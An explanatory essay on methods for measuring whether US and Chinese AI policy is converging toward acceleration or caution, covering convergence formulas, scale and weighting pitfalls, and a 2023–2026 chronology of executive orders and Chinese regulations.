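# Measuring whether United States and Chinese AI policy is converging on acceleration or caution

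## What is compared, and what would count as convergence

Policy convergence is the growing similarity of policies in different countries. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s, often in fields such as environmental regulation. More recently, observers have applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States and China. Some see both governments moving toward acceleration, meaning policy intended to speed the development or use of AI, such as subsidies, public procurement or the removal of rules. Others see both moving toward caution, meaning policy intended to limit the risks of AI, such as testing duties, approval requirements or spending on safety research.

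Either version of the claim combines two questions, whether the gap between US and Chinese policy has narrowed and whether either government changed its policy because of what the other did. In *Cross-national policy convergence* (2005), the political scientist Christoph Knill defined convergence as any increase in similarity between one or more characteristics of a policy, "regardless of the causal processes". By that definition, a narrower gap is enough to show convergence. Showing mutual influence, where one government's policy changes the other's, requires separate evidence because, as Knill noted, policies can grow alike through similar but isolated domestic events.

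In 2023, for example, US policy moved closer to China's on the narrow question of whether AI developers must report to the national government. In July Chinese regulators published rules for generative AI services, building on an existing duty to register algorithms with the state. In October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. American developers had not previously owed the federal government comparable reports.

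Yet Biden's statement of purpose lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and national security, and mentions neither China nor its rules. A common shock, meaning an outside event that both governments react to, is the likelier explanation, since the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Each government may then have made an independent response, a change it would have made whatever the other did. This is a judgement of plausibility, because the narrowing would look the same if one government had influenced the other. Influence can also occur without narrowing, because a government may respond to a rival by doing the opposite.

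If both governments loosen their rules by the same amount, the distance between their policies stays the same. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, call this common movement. Until someone measures that distance, saying that both countries are accelerating establishes only common movement.

The answer also depends on whether an analyst compares policy objectives, instruments or the settings of those instruments, all of which Knill's definition allows. In *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey that runs to May 2026, Jernite, Chen and colleagues found that the two countries have comparable goals but use different instruments to pursue them. In their account, the US government relies on voluntary commitments and on lawsuits after harm has occurred, while the Chinese government adapts its legal rules in advance and directs investment itself.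 Neither the similarity in goals nor the difference in instruments measures change over time.

### Outputs before outcomes

Policy outputs are the laws, orders, budgets and plans a government adopts. Outcomes are the effects that follow, which also depend on many other things. Holzinger and Knill measured outputs because governments respond to problems, competitors and treaties, and those responses should be visible in what they adopt.

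Filings in China's registry for generative AI can increase while the rules stay the same, so an increase does not by itself show that China has loosened its controls. Providers file their services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports 64 filings for 2023 and 238 for 2024. But the rules for generative AI dated only from July 2023, and more companies had products to file in 2024. Singer and Sheehan connect the rise with official confidence that regulators can control what the models put out.

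Starting with outputs means that a policy counts in full even if nobody carries it out. Holzinger and Knill concede that a programme's adoption poorly predicts its implementation. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan judge too vague to enforce. In the United States, Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions that Biden's order assigned to over 50 federal bodies. President Donald Trump revoked the order in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The same reservation applies to counts of strategy documents, which Stanford HAI treats as evidence of intent, not progress, in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

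Some things that look like policy fall outside the definition. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan described AI Plus, a Chinese campaign to spread AI through the economy, as a rallying cry with no action plan or division of duties among ministries. The following month, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on carrying it out, and an analyst can score these as an output. In autumn 2026, Trump said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Because the companies signed it, the accord counts as a government output only if the government attaches something to it.

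### One scale or two

Acceleration and caution need separate scales because governments often pursue both at once. China's State Council published its AI Plus opinions, a move toward acceleration, on 26 August 2025, and in September companies had to start labelling AI-generated content, a move toward caution. These moves would roughly cancel out on a single scale, hiding the increase in both that separate scales would show.

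American documents also combine acceleration with caution. Biden's order promised support for research, training and foreign talent alongside its reporting duties. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, describes a race for global dominance and rests on three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Yet *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists first a section on government evaluations of national security risks in frontier models, the most capable ones. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, also includes interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. Trump's order of June 2026 names both goals in its title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register,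 2026).

Combining acceleration and caution into a single scale can hide large differences between countries. Suppose country A scores 8 out of 10 for acceleration and 7 for caution, while country B scores 2 and 1. Subtracting caution from acceleration gives both countries a score of 1, although A does a great deal of both and B does little of either. Separate scales would show a 6-point difference in both acceleration and caution.

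Using a single scale from acceleration to caution still has some support. Singer and Sheehan describe Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a cycle in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and favour growth when they feel behind. That account fits a single scale fairly well up to 2024, but less well in 2025, when they found officials promoting adoption and tightening some controls at once, while Chinese models were strong and the economy was weak. Scoring acceleration and caution separately would show whether one falls when the other rises, and therefore whether a single scale is enough.

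The test is biased because it counts the removal of rules as acceleration, so every repeal of a safety duty raises the acceleration score and lowers the caution score by definition. An analyst should also run the comparison without repeals.

### Safety from what

Direction is also harder to judge when people disagree about the purpose of a rule. Holzinger and Knill give the example of media regulation, where limits on harmful content compete with freedom of information, so there is no agreed "top" for regulation to move toward. Chinese AI rules raise the same problem because they often combine safety with control of political content.

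The reporting duties in Biden's order reflected caution about catastrophic risk. They applied to what the order calls dual-use foundation models, large general-purpose models that could help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Until the order's technical conditions were set, the duties covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms required content to promote socialist values, and the regulator's compliance audits focus on how models answer politically sensitive questions. Singer and Sheehan report that before late 2022, "AI safety" in China had largely meant content control.

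That has partly changed. Senior Chinese academics close to the government began writing about loss of human control, and Xi Jinping warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks from AI. Around the start of 2025, sixteen companies announced safety commitments much like those international developers had made in Seoul the year before. Most of this is speech by experts, leaders and companies, and little of it is an output in the sense used above, so counting it as binding caution would overstate the change.

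The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. In zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official Chinese documents, it appears as "safety" in one document's title and "security" in another's. Searching for only one of the English words will therefore miss part of the material, while searching for *anquan* will return documents on topics ranging from loss of control to censorship.

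If an analyst pools all these duties, China in 2023 and the United States under Biden both look cautious, even though they were cautious about different things. Separate categories for catastrophic risk, political content, and ordinary harms such as fraud or danger to children reduce this problem, but some rules fit more than one category. For example, a label on synthetic video protects people from deepfakes but can also help a state manage information, so the analyst has to classify such a rule article by article.

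The political category also applies to American texts. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), went further. It told the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. These provisions are far weaker than a duty to file a model with a censor, but coders who look for political content only in Chinese texts will miss them.

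### Who makes the policy

An American president acts mainly through executive orders, which direct federal agencies and which the next president can revoke in a day. Only Congress can pass statutes. It has passed few on AI, among them the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Agencies turn orders and statutes into specific requirements. Biden, for instance, had the Commerce Department collect reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025), which evaluates advanced models and works with companies on voluntary standards.

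In China, the Communist Party leadership sets the direction and the State Council issues the main plans and opinions. The Cyberspace Administration writes most of the rules on content and algorithms. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, gained influence after 2022 as the leadership worried about growth. Singer and Sheehan see a sign of this in the 2023 measures on generative AI. Chinese officials gauge a ministry's influence partly by signature order, and the commission signed second, after the Cyberspace Administration and ahead of five other bodies.

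A Chinese document's title gives a first indication of its force. "Measures" usually bind companies, "opinions" direct ministries and lower levels of government, and a "framework" offers guidance. No American instrument matches any of these exactly. The latest Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, binds government bodies throughout China, as Jernite and colleagues explain, and has no American equivalent.

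An analyst has to decide whether to include American state laws before calculating anything. According to Stanford HAI, federal policy shifted toward deregulation in 2025, while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. California's law of September 2025 requires developers of large models to disclose safety protocols and report incidents. In China, local rules that contradict national ones are invalid. A comparison of national governments alone will therefore show the United States loosening its rules in 2025, whereas one that includes the states may show it tightening them.

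### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

The table gives dates of signature or release for the United States and, for China, the dates in the zh-ai-community index.

| Date | Country | Output | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2023 | China | Interim measures on generative AI | Duties on providers, softer than in the April draft | zh-ai-community |
| 30 October 2023 | US | Executive Order 14110 | Reporting duties, with support for research and talent | Federal Register |
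| 20 January 2025 | US | Executive Order 14148 | Revocation of Order 14110 | Trump administration |
| 23 January 2025 | US | Executive Order 14179 | Goal of "global AI dominance"; review of actions taken under Order 14110 | Federal Register |
| 14 March 2025 | China | Measures on labelling AI-generated content | Visible labels and hidden metadata, from September 2025 | zh-ai-community |
| 23 July 2025 | US | AI Action Plan | Promotion of AI, with some risk evaluation | Stanford HAI |
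| 26 August 2025 | China | State Council opinions on AI Plus | Spread of AI through the economy | zh-ai-community |
| 11 December 2025 | US | Executive Order 14365 | Action against state AI laws | Federal Register |
| 10 April 2026 | China | Interim measures on human-like AI services | Rules for chatbots that imitate human company | zh-ai-community |
| 2 June 2026 | US | Executive Order 14409 | Cyber defence; voluntary framework for frontier models | Federal Register |
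| 14 September 2026 | China | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance on AI risks | zh-ai-community |
| 4 October 2026 | US | "Super Intelligence Force" | Federal task force on AI | Fortune |

The January 2025 revocation took place on 20 January, according to the official text, which lists it among 78 revocations, most of them unrelated to AI. Trump's December 2025 order instead credits it to the order of 23 January, and Stanford HAI's timeline does much the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that startled the American industry, also on 20 January. An analyst using the later date could mistake the repeal for a reaction to R1, but the 2024 Republican platform had already promised it.

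In his December 2025 order, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it found onerous. He also asked for draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety. The order did not itself strike down any state law.

Six months later Trump moved some way back toward caution. He signed an order giving agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would engage with the government before releasing frontier models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). He had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI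 order, then quietly signed another one*.

The October task force counts as an output, but there is very little in it to score. Trump told it to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. He did not specify its powers, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. The bills on frontier AI before Congress that autumn do not count yet, because none had become law by early December 2026.

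For China, the main weakness is coverage. The zh-ai-community index holds 40 documents from 2017 to 2026. It includes versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework but not version 2.0, which came out in September 2025. The index is good enough for dating well-known documents, but yearly counts of its entries would reflect the editors' selection as well as the government's activity.

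## Formulas for the gap between two countries' policies

Holzinger and Knill measure the degree, direction and scope of convergence. Degree is how much the standard deviation of countries' policy scores (how far they typically lie from their mean) falls between two dates. Direction is the change in the mean over the same period. A rising mean usually indicates stricter rules or more state intervention. Scope is the number of countries and policies that a given cause of convergence affects, out of all those under study.

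Measuring the direction of convergence requires policies that vary by degree, as pollution limits do. Holzinger and Knill warn that a choice between policy instruments rarely has a direction, since few instruments are inherently stricter than others. For example, allowing lawsuits after harm is not inherently stricter or looser than requiring a filing before release. An analyst therefore has to score the strictness of each country's rules first, say from 0 for no binding duty to 10 for the most demanding rules, and any error in the scores carries over into the formulas' results.

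Degree and direction together allow six patterns.

| Standard deviation | Mean | Holzinger and Knill's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Diversity and level of regulation both persist |
| No change | Shifts up or down | Common movement, with neither convergence nor divergence |
| Falls | No change | Convergence, at the same level of regulation |
| Falls | Shifts up or down | Convergence at the top or bottom |
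| Rises | No change | Divergence, at the same level of regulation |
| Rises | Shifts up or down | Divergence, but common movement |

In the second row, both governments loosen their rules by the same amount, so the mean falls and the standard deviation does not change.

The last row needs more care with only two countries. Suppose the US score falls from 4 to 2 while China stays at 7. The standard deviation rises and the mean drops by a point, so the pair fits the row for common movement even though China has not moved. A change in one country's score shifts the mean of a pair by half that amount, but barely shifts the mean of a group of 24.

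For two countries, scope is measured by counting the policies on which the gap narrowed. An analyst might score ten areas, such as model testing, content labels and chatbots for children, and report that the gap narrowed in six of them. The count is useful because results differ greatly between policies, so one prominent AI rule is a poor guide to the whole field. Holzinger (2006), in *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis*, used data on 40 environmental policies in 24 countries between 1970 and 2000. Her convergence score was 0.44 for the mere presence of policies that an international agreement required, and 0.05 for the exact settings of policies unrelated to trade.

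### Three invented cases

With two countries, the standard deviation of the scores adds no information to the gap between them, because it is always a fixed fraction of that gap. If the US score is U and the Chinese score is C, the mean is (U + C)/2 and each score lies |C − U|/2 away from it. The population standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Since the two distances are equal, it is also |C − U|/2, or half the gap. The sample version, which divides by one less than the number of countries, is about 0.71 of the gap.

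The table applies this to three invented pairs of scores. Its last column shows the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Case | US | China | Gap | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Common movement | 4 → 2 | 7 → 5 | 3 → 3 | 5.5 → 3.5 | 1.5 → 1.5 | 0.27 → 0.43 |
| (b) Convergence downward | 4 → 3 | 7 → 4 | 3 → 1 | 5.5 → 3.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 0.27 → 0.14 |
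| (c) Convergence from opposite directions | 2 → 4 | 6 → 5 | 4 → 1 | 4 → 4.5 | 2 → 0.5 | 0.50 → 0.11 |

Cases (a) and (b) start from the same scores and have the same fall in the mean, so only the gap distinguishes them. In (a) both governments loosen by two points, while in (b) China loosens three times as much as the United States. In case (c) the United States tightens and China loosens. Because the mean rises by half a point, this case counts as convergence at the top in Holzinger and Knill's scheme, but that label omits China's loosening.

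The change in the signed gap, C − U, equals China's change minus the US change, so keeping the sign lets an analyst work out how much each country contributed to closing the gap. In case (c), the US movement accounts for two of the three points and the Chinese movement for one. This breakdown gives no evidence that either government was reacting to the other.

The signed gap also shows when the two countries swap positions, which the other measures miss. Suppose the United States goes from 4 to 7 and China from 7 to 4. The absolute gap is still 3, the mean is still 5.5, and the pair falls in the first row of Holzinger and Knill's scheme, the row for no change. But the signed gap has gone from 3 to −3. Political scientists measure such changes in countries' rankings separately, as gamma convergence.

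Knill lists another type, delta convergence, which measures how close countries come to an exemplary model. It can occur even if the gap between the countries doesn't change. If the United States goes from 2 to 4 and China from 5 to 7, both move two points closer to a model that scores 10 but remain three points apart. Claims that both countries are approaching some international standard are usually claims of delta convergence.

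### Dividing by the mean

In case (a) the gap does not change, but the coefficient of variation rises from 0.27 to 0.43 because its denominator, the mean, falls. This rise could be mistaken for divergence.

Relative measures make more sense for income, where a difference of $1,000 matters less among rich countries than among poor ones. A strictness scale has no natural zero, and it has a maximum, so an analyst could just as well score laxity by subtracting each strictness score from 10. Case (a) then becomes 6 → 8 for the United States and 3 → 5 for China, and the coefficient of variation falls from 0.33 to 0.23, so the same laws now appear to be converging. Seth and Yalonetzky (2016), in *Has the world converged?*, consider this choice for development indicators with an upper limit, which statisticians can report as attainments or shortfalls. They conclude that relative measures of convergence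 are misleading for these indicators and that absolute ones are more appropriate. The same reasoning favours the plain gap for strictness scores.

In a larger group, a single country can also reverse the result. Among 17 countries that limited sulphur in gas oil, Holzinger found that the coefficient of variation rose from 0.77 in 1990 to 0.98 in 2000. Without Bulgaria, it fell from 0.49 to 0.18, which changed the result from divergence to convergence. A US–China comparison has only two countries, so neither can be removed as an outlier. Its result depends heavily on four scores, two at the start and two at the end. If each could be wrong by half a point, the change in the gap could be wrong by up to two points, enough to eliminate the convergence in case (b).

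### Catching up

Sigma convergence, the kind described so far, is a fall in the spread of scores. Beta convergence means that countries that start further from the endpoint move toward it faster. The usual example comes from economics, where poor countries converge with rich ones if they grow faster.

Economists look for it with a regression across countries:

change = α + β × starting score + error

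If every country closes the same fraction b of its distance to a common endpoint E, each country's score changes by b(E − starting score). The coefficient β on the starting score then equals −b, so a negative β counts as evidence of convergence.

With two countries, the regression has two observations and two unknowns, α and β. A straight line always fits two points exactly, so there is no residual error, the uncertainty of β can't be calculated, and no pair of scores could contradict the model. The slope is the change in the signed gap divided by the starting gap, which is 0 in case (a), −0.67 in case (b) and −0.75 in case (c). For case (c), the line implies an endpoint of 4.67, but that figure comes from the same two points and is untested.

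The two-country formula shows why beta convergence need not bring sigma convergence, a warning Knill gives for larger groups. The new gap equals (1 + β) times the old one, so the gap shrinks only if β is between −2 and 0. If β is −2, the countries swap places. The lower one moves up by the full width of the gap and the higher one moves down by the same amount, so they end up as far apart as before.

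### Following the gap over time

The alternative is to use many dates instead of many countries. Nahar and Inder (1998), in *Testing Convergence in Economic Growth for OECD Countries*, wanted to know whether an individual economy was converging, which a single regression across countries cannot show. They studied income per person in 22 countries from 1950 to 1990. For each country and year they took the distance from the group's average and squared it, so that positive and negative distances would count alike. They then fitted a curve through the squared distances:

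squared distance in year t = θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t² + … + θₖtᵏ + error

A country is converging if the average slope of this curve is below zero. Nahar and Inder found strong evidence of convergence for 20 of the 22 countries. They also measured each country's gap to the United States, which sometimes gave a different result. Australia and New Zealand were converging toward the average but moving away from the United States, while France and Iceland did the reverse. The two results cannot differ in this way when there are only two countries, because each country's distance from the average is always half the gap between them.

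Other economists test whether the gap is stationary, which roughly means that it fluctuates around a constant level. *A Pair-Wise Approach to Testing for Output and Growth Convergence* (2004) examines the gap between every possible pair of economies and requires each gap to be stationary with a constant mean. That definition suits countries that have finished converging, but it doesn't suit the question of whether US and Chinese AI policy is converging, because two governments that stayed three points apart for decades would pass. Nahar and Inder point out that a gap that is still closing has a changing mean, so a test for stationarity can also reject convergence while it is under way. They think this explains why earlier studies found no convergence among rich countries whose incomes were visibly getting closer.

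In *Interpreting Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis*, Bernard and Durlauf show that cross-country regressions use a weaker notion of convergence than time-series tests. A negative β and a failed time-series test can therefore both be correct for the same countries.

This test is hard to apply to US and Chinese AI policy because there are so few dates to compare. Nahar and Inder had 41 annual observations for each country. The years 2023 to 2026 provide four, and fitting a straight line to them leaves only two degrees of freedom. Scoring policy every month would give 48 observations, but most would repeat the previous month's score because laws rarely change from one month to the next. The test assumes independent errors, so the repeats would make the result look far more certain than it is. Holzinger considers yearly data too frequent for policy outputs and prefers intervals of five or ten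 years. Over a period this short, a graph of the signed gap, marked with the dates of the main legal changes, is more informative than a significance test.

### Distances on an ordered scale

All of these formulas subtract one score from another, which assumes that a step from 2 to 3 is as large as a step from 7 to 8. Policy scores seldom justify that assumption. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for scoring the AI policies of the European Union and seven countries, including the United States and China. Its scale has five steps: no provision, a general statement, a partial mechanism, a clear operating provision and a fully specified response. The order is reasonable, but nothing establishes that the steps are equal in size.

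Unequal steps on a scale can change whether a gap appears to grow. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied the reading scores of American children from kindergarten to third grade. Test scores also rank people without fixing the distances between them, so Bond and Lang stretched and compressed the scale while keeping every child in the same order. On some of these scales, the gap between black and white children did not grow, and on others it grew twice as much as on the published scale.

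The same exercise changes the result in case (a), where the scores 2, 4, 5 and 7 showed common movement. Relabelling them as 1, 5, 6 and 7 keeps their order but produces divergence, with the gap growing over time from 2 to 5. Relabelling them as 3, 4, 5 and 9 also keeps their order but produces convergence, with the gap shrinking from 5 to 2. No law has changed under either relabelling. In case (b), relabelling the scores 3, 4 and 7 as 1, 6 and 8 turns a narrowing gap into one that grows from 2 to 5.

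In case (c), the gap narrows under any such relabelling. The two countries start at 2 and 6 and finish at 4 and 5, so the final gap lies inside the original one. More generally, if both final scores lie between the two starting scores, and at least one country has moved, the gap has narrowed on every scale that keeps the same order. If either final score lies outside that range, some relabelling will show divergence, unless the two countries finish with identical scores. Convergence is therefore easier to establish when the countries move toward each other than when both move toward acceleration and one moves faster.

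Bond and Lang consider accepting only conclusions that hold on every scale, but they expect this would often leave too little to say. They also consider tying scores to an outcome people care about, such as later earnings. For AI rules, the equivalent might be the cost of compliance or the number of months a rule delays a model's release. These measures have real units, but they capture only part of what makes a rule strict.

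### Zeros and ceilings

Another problem is how to score two countries that both have no rule. If their gap is counted as zero, the first to regulate creates divergence. Holzinger tested two ways of scoring such pairs, using data on whether countries had environmental policies. When she rated two countries without a policy as dissimilar, similarity rose from 0.03 in 1970 to 0.65 in 2000, which is strong convergence. When she rated them as similar, it fell from 0.82 to 0.74, a slight divergence.

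Holzinger prefers the first coding because it matches what happened in environmental policy, where one country after another adopted rules. That reason is weaker for AI. A missing environmental rule mostly meant that a government had not yet addressed the subject, whereas President Trump's repeal of Biden's order in January 2025 was a deliberate choice. It would be odd to rate two governments as completely dissimilar when both had decided against a testing duty. An analyst can largely avoid this problem by recording repeals and explicit decisions not to regulate separately from silence.

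New rules can also distort the mean. If it is taken only over countries that have a rule, policy can appear to loosen while regulation is spreading. Holzinger's example is the limit on coliform bacteria in bathing water. The average limit rose from 1,000 per 100 millilitres in 1970 to 8,000 in 2000, mainly because more countries adopted a first limit, most often 10,000. Only two countries had a limit in 1970, both of them strict, and only those two later relaxed theirs.

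A country's score cannot rise above the scale's maximum, even if the country tightens its policy further. Suppose the United States goes from 5 to 8 while China, starting at 9, adds duties that would be worth three points if the scale continued. China's score stops at 10, so the recorded gap falls from 4 to 2, although both governments tightened by the same amount.

The floor of the scale can hide loosening in the same way, and this is the more likely problem when comparing national governments. Trump's December 2025 order set out to challenge state AI laws in court. If the federal score is already 0, meaning no binding federal duty, the order cannot lower it, while any loosening by China in the same period would show up as convergence. An analyst can check for this problem by looking for scores clustered at either end of the scale. If the average of two scores is 1, for example, they cannot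 be more than 2 points apart, so a small gap there is weak evidence that the governments agree.

A milder version of this effect appears when many policies are already identical. These policies cannot converge further, so including them lowers the average. For each policy, Holzinger excluded the pairs of countries that were already fully similar. This raised measured convergence in the presence of policies in the 1990s from 0.35 to 0.51.

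### Weights

The overall gap also depends on how much each component counts. For example, an index might have two components, duties on catastrophic risk and duties on content, with China stricter on both. Suppose the gap on catastrophic risk narrows from 4 to 1 while the gap on content widens from 2 to 4. With equal weights, the overall gap falls from 3 to 2.5. If catastrophic risk counts for a quarter and content for three quarters, the overall gap rises from 2.5 to 3.25. The overall gap widens whenever catastrophic risk counts for less than 40 per cent, and no fact about either country determines whether its weight should be 30 or 50 per cent.

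Prabhakar and colleagues give their five categories equal weight by default and say that the effect of the weights still needs to be examined. One category covers economic benefits and innovation, and the others cover safety, feasibility, scope and individual rights. Because of the economic category, a country could raise its total by adopting a well-designed programme to promote AI, which is acceleration as defined here. Prabhakar and colleagues report each category separately so that a high total does not hide a weak result on safety. A measure of convergence should use these separate results and give the range of weights over which the overall verdict holds.

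Differences can also cancel out when each country is stricter on a different component. If China is 3 points stricter on content and the United States is 3 points stricter on catastrophic risk, the gap between their totals is zero even though their rules are very different. Averaging the absolute gaps on the two components gives 3, which better describes the difference.

### Start dates

The choice of start date is especially risky here because US policy reversed in January 2025. The invented scores below roughly follow real events. They reflect new US reporting duties in 2023 and their repeal in 2025, and give the US a little credit for the voluntary framework on frontier models in 2026. China's scores tighten and then hold steady.

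| End of year | US | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2023 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2026 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026, but in 2026 it was still four times as large as in 2023, so the choice of start year determines whether a comparison finds convergence or divergence. The start year mattered less in Holzinger's environmental data, where measured convergence across all policies was 0.10 in the 1970s, 0.18 in the 1980s and 0.37 in the 1990s. Changing it altered the amount of convergence but not the direction.

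Even "since 2025" is ambiguous, because the repeal of Biden's order counts as a change if the baseline is 1 January 2025 but not if it is 31 January. Prabhakar and colleagues fix a cutoff date for every assessment and list the legal texts in force or adopted by then, so readers can at least see whether an event falls before or after the cutoff. Comparing every pair of dates is a further safeguard. Of the six possible comparisons between the four dates in the table, two show the gap narrowing and four show it widening.

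## Scoring how strict the binding rules are

The United States regulates AI far more than China does when measured by the number of laws passed. Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related laws in the United States between 2016 and 2025, the most of any G20 country, and one in China.

That ranking depends heavily on the counting rule. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the figures, describes a software search of legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", supplemented by AI analysis and manual checks. An enacted law counts once, however many AI provisions it contains, and pending bills do not count.

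A search of legislatures misses most Chinese AI regulation because ministries issue it. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) identifies three documents as the most concrete, covering recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration issued the first two jointly with other ministries and drafted the third. The count gives China only one entry, which cannot represent all three documents and the 2025 labelling measures. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) instead sorts countries by the kind of obligation they impose, which reverses the order of the two countries. China is its most extensive example of binding AI duties made through secondary legislation or amendments to existing laws, while the United States has no comprehensive federal regulation.

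The American total also depends on what is counted as one law. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers 147 AI-related enactments between January 2020 and March 2025, roughly six times Stanford HAI's figure for a shorter period. In ETO's AGORA archive, single sections of a large act can have their own records, whereas Stanford HAI counts the whole act once.

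Most of the 147 come from the National Defense Authorization Acts, the yearly laws that set defence policy. They mainly commission studies, fund activities, convene experts or order further guidance, and very few set performance requirements. One section allows grants for teaching AI and other subjects to school cadets, and another has the Coast Guard assess unmanned vessels. Neither section places any requirement on companies that develop AI.

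Measuring how fully a document covers a risk is better than counting titles. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's scores for 684 federal documents. A document scores 1 if it does not mention a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly and 3 if it sets out explicit measures, usually in at least a paragraph. For nearly every type of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it score 3. But the collection mixes enacted and proposed texts, so the scores mainly measure attention to risks, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge.

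Governments elsewhere can also be active on AI without making many binding rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) coded individual provisions in 20 jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which included risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

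### From clauses to a score

A stringency score is meant to measure how much a rule requires of those it binds. The scheme below is one simple way to build one, using the earlier 0 to 10 scale.

The analyst first checks whether a text legally binds anyone outside government. If it doesn't, it scores 0. Otherwise, it earns up to two points on each of five components.

| Component | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
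|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No company | Some companies, such as those above a size threshold or those serving the public | Developers and providers generally |
| Duties | None | Reasonable efforts | A definite result or action |
| Timing | Duties apply only after release | Reports before release, or checks before release for some products | Checks before release for all products covered |
| Penalties in the rule itself | None | Warnings, correction orders or small fines | Suspension, large fines or prison |
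| Enforcement | No sign of it | Occasional action | Routine checks with consequences |

One rule often contains several duties of different strength. For the examples here, the duties score is the average over four duties: limits on what a system may produce, accuracy of its output, quality of its training data, and reports to the government. A longer list, averaged the same way, would be a fairer measure of rules on other subjects, such as the testing of dangerous capabilities.

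Timing is the component most open to dispute, because it scores China's advance rules higher than the American reliance on lawsuits after harm. A large enough damages award can deter a company as much as a filing requirement can. An analyst who gives points for early checks should also report the result without those points.

Legal force is a gate in this measure instead of a sixth component. Prabhakar and colleagues treat it as one sub-criterion among many and score it from 1 to 5. On their scale, the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework would get 2. Treating legal force as one sub-criterion suits a framework meant to assess how well a policy is designed, but it suits a measure of strictness much less because of the weights.

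Their overall score is a weighted average at three levels:

overall score = sum of (category weight × criterion weight × sub-criterion weight × score)

Under the default weights, a government could turn a binding law into voluntary guidance with the same wording and barely change its score. Each of the five categories has a weight of 1/5. Enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, and legal force is one of at least four sub-criteria under enforceability. Legal force therefore makes up at most 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120 of the total, and a drop from 5 to 1 on it would lower the total by no more than about 0.03 points. Even if the whole enforceability criterion fell from 5 to 1, the total would fall by only 0.13.

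### Weights borrowed from other fields

The usual model for indices of this kind is the Environmental Policy Stringency index of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It scores policy instruments, such as carbon taxes and emission limits, from 0 to 6, averages them within groups, and then averages the groups with equal weight. One group is support for clean technology, which makes sense for pollution because subsidies for clean power put dirty power at a disadvantage. In an AI index, the same method would count AI subsidies as stricter rules, mixing acceleration with caution.

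Equal weights are also hard to defend when some powers are much harsher than others. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws on misinformation, weights each government's powers by severity: 1 point if the law covers the subject, 1 for ordering corrections, 2 for removing content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. As a check, it also counts every power equally and finds the same regional pattern, with the highest averages in the Asia-Pacific and African groups and the lowest in the Western European group.

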